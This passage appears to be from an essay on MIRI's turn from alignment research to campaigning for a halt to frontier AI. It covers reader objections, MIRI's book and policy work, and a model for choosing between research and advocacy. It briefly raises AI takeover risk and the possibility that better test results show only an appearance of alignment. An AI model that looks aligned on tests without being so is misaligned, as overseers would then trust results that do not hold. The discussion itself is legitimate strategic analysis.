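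In a poll that autumn, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, so doubts about whether research would succeed must have mattered as well as the shortage of time. Soares and Yudkowsky were especially pessimistic. They thought people should stop trying to align superintelligence at their present level of intelligence and find ways to enhance human intelligence first.

Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better suited to medium- and long-term research, especially research that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them. She also expected to influence decision makers at the companies sooner than governments. A reader questioned the pessimism about alignment, arguing that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach and that many of them shared the same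 basic ideas. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it, and the reader thought alignment might look just as hopeless until somebody found better concepts. MIRI's failures are good evidence against its own approaches but much weaker evidence against approaches that nobody has tried.

Another reader worried that if alignment then seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose credibility even if the progress was an illusion. Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Recent models have better test results, which could be real progress on alignment or only the appearance of it.

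The institute then did much of what it had announced. Its 2024 communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and the governance team drafted an international agreement to go with it. Some members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI (2025) considered it too early to judge its effect. The institute expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and still supported a little alignment research. In October 2026 Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI but let specialised work on cancer and driverless cars continue (IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*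 (2026)).

No government has agreed to a halt, so MIRI's change of strategy hasn't yet led to any measurable delay in AI development. It has shown that researchers can become effective campaigners, which some people doubted. One commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, for example, wondered whether MIRI's technical staff had the right skills. But their warnings carry some weight because, unlike most campaigners, they spent two decades trying to solve the alignment problem themselves.

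### What should decide one person's choice

How hard someone thinks alignment is should strongly affect which strategy they favor, though in a less obvious way than the two camps suggest. The model treats each extra person-year as equally useful. But suppose alignment takes 20,000 person-years, 1,000 people will work on it for five years, and partial success is no help. The field would finish only a quarter of the work, and adding one brilliant researcher or a week's delay would make no difference. It would need 15 more years, or AI that could reliably do most of the work. People convinced that alignment is this hard therefore have another reason to want a halt rather than a few more days. People who think the danger is serious but uncertain have more options. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the view that if the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and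 40%, many technical and political measures each help a little and people should try all of them.

The time left before the decisive advances in AI affects both strategies. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if those advances are two to ten years away, with direct work most valuable towards the shorter end of that range and money towards the longer. Someone who expects the advances by the end of 2027 should probably use the skills they already have. A new doctorate would come too late, as would a law that took effect only after an 18-month delay. With ten years, a student has time to learn either job, and a campaign has time to recover from losing an election or two.

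Someone who would be equally good at both should lean towards advocacy because it is the smaller field, unless its opponents have so much money that one more campaigner would make no difference. A neglected specialism within alignment could reverse that. For example, few groups work on how to verify research done by AI, so someone who can contribute to one may be harder to replace than a new lobbyist.

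But few people are equally good at both, and personal skill can easily outweigh the difference in size. In the model, a researcher ten times as productive as the average has to gain 18 days to justify leaving, while a mediocre one needs only a few hours. Somebody who enjoys persuading strangers and has stopped making progress on technical problems should at least try the other work. An engineer who can design a test that a regulator could use should try it too, and can do so without giving up research. As one commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* pointed out, a person can also keep trying to solve alignment and give money to those trying to stop the race.
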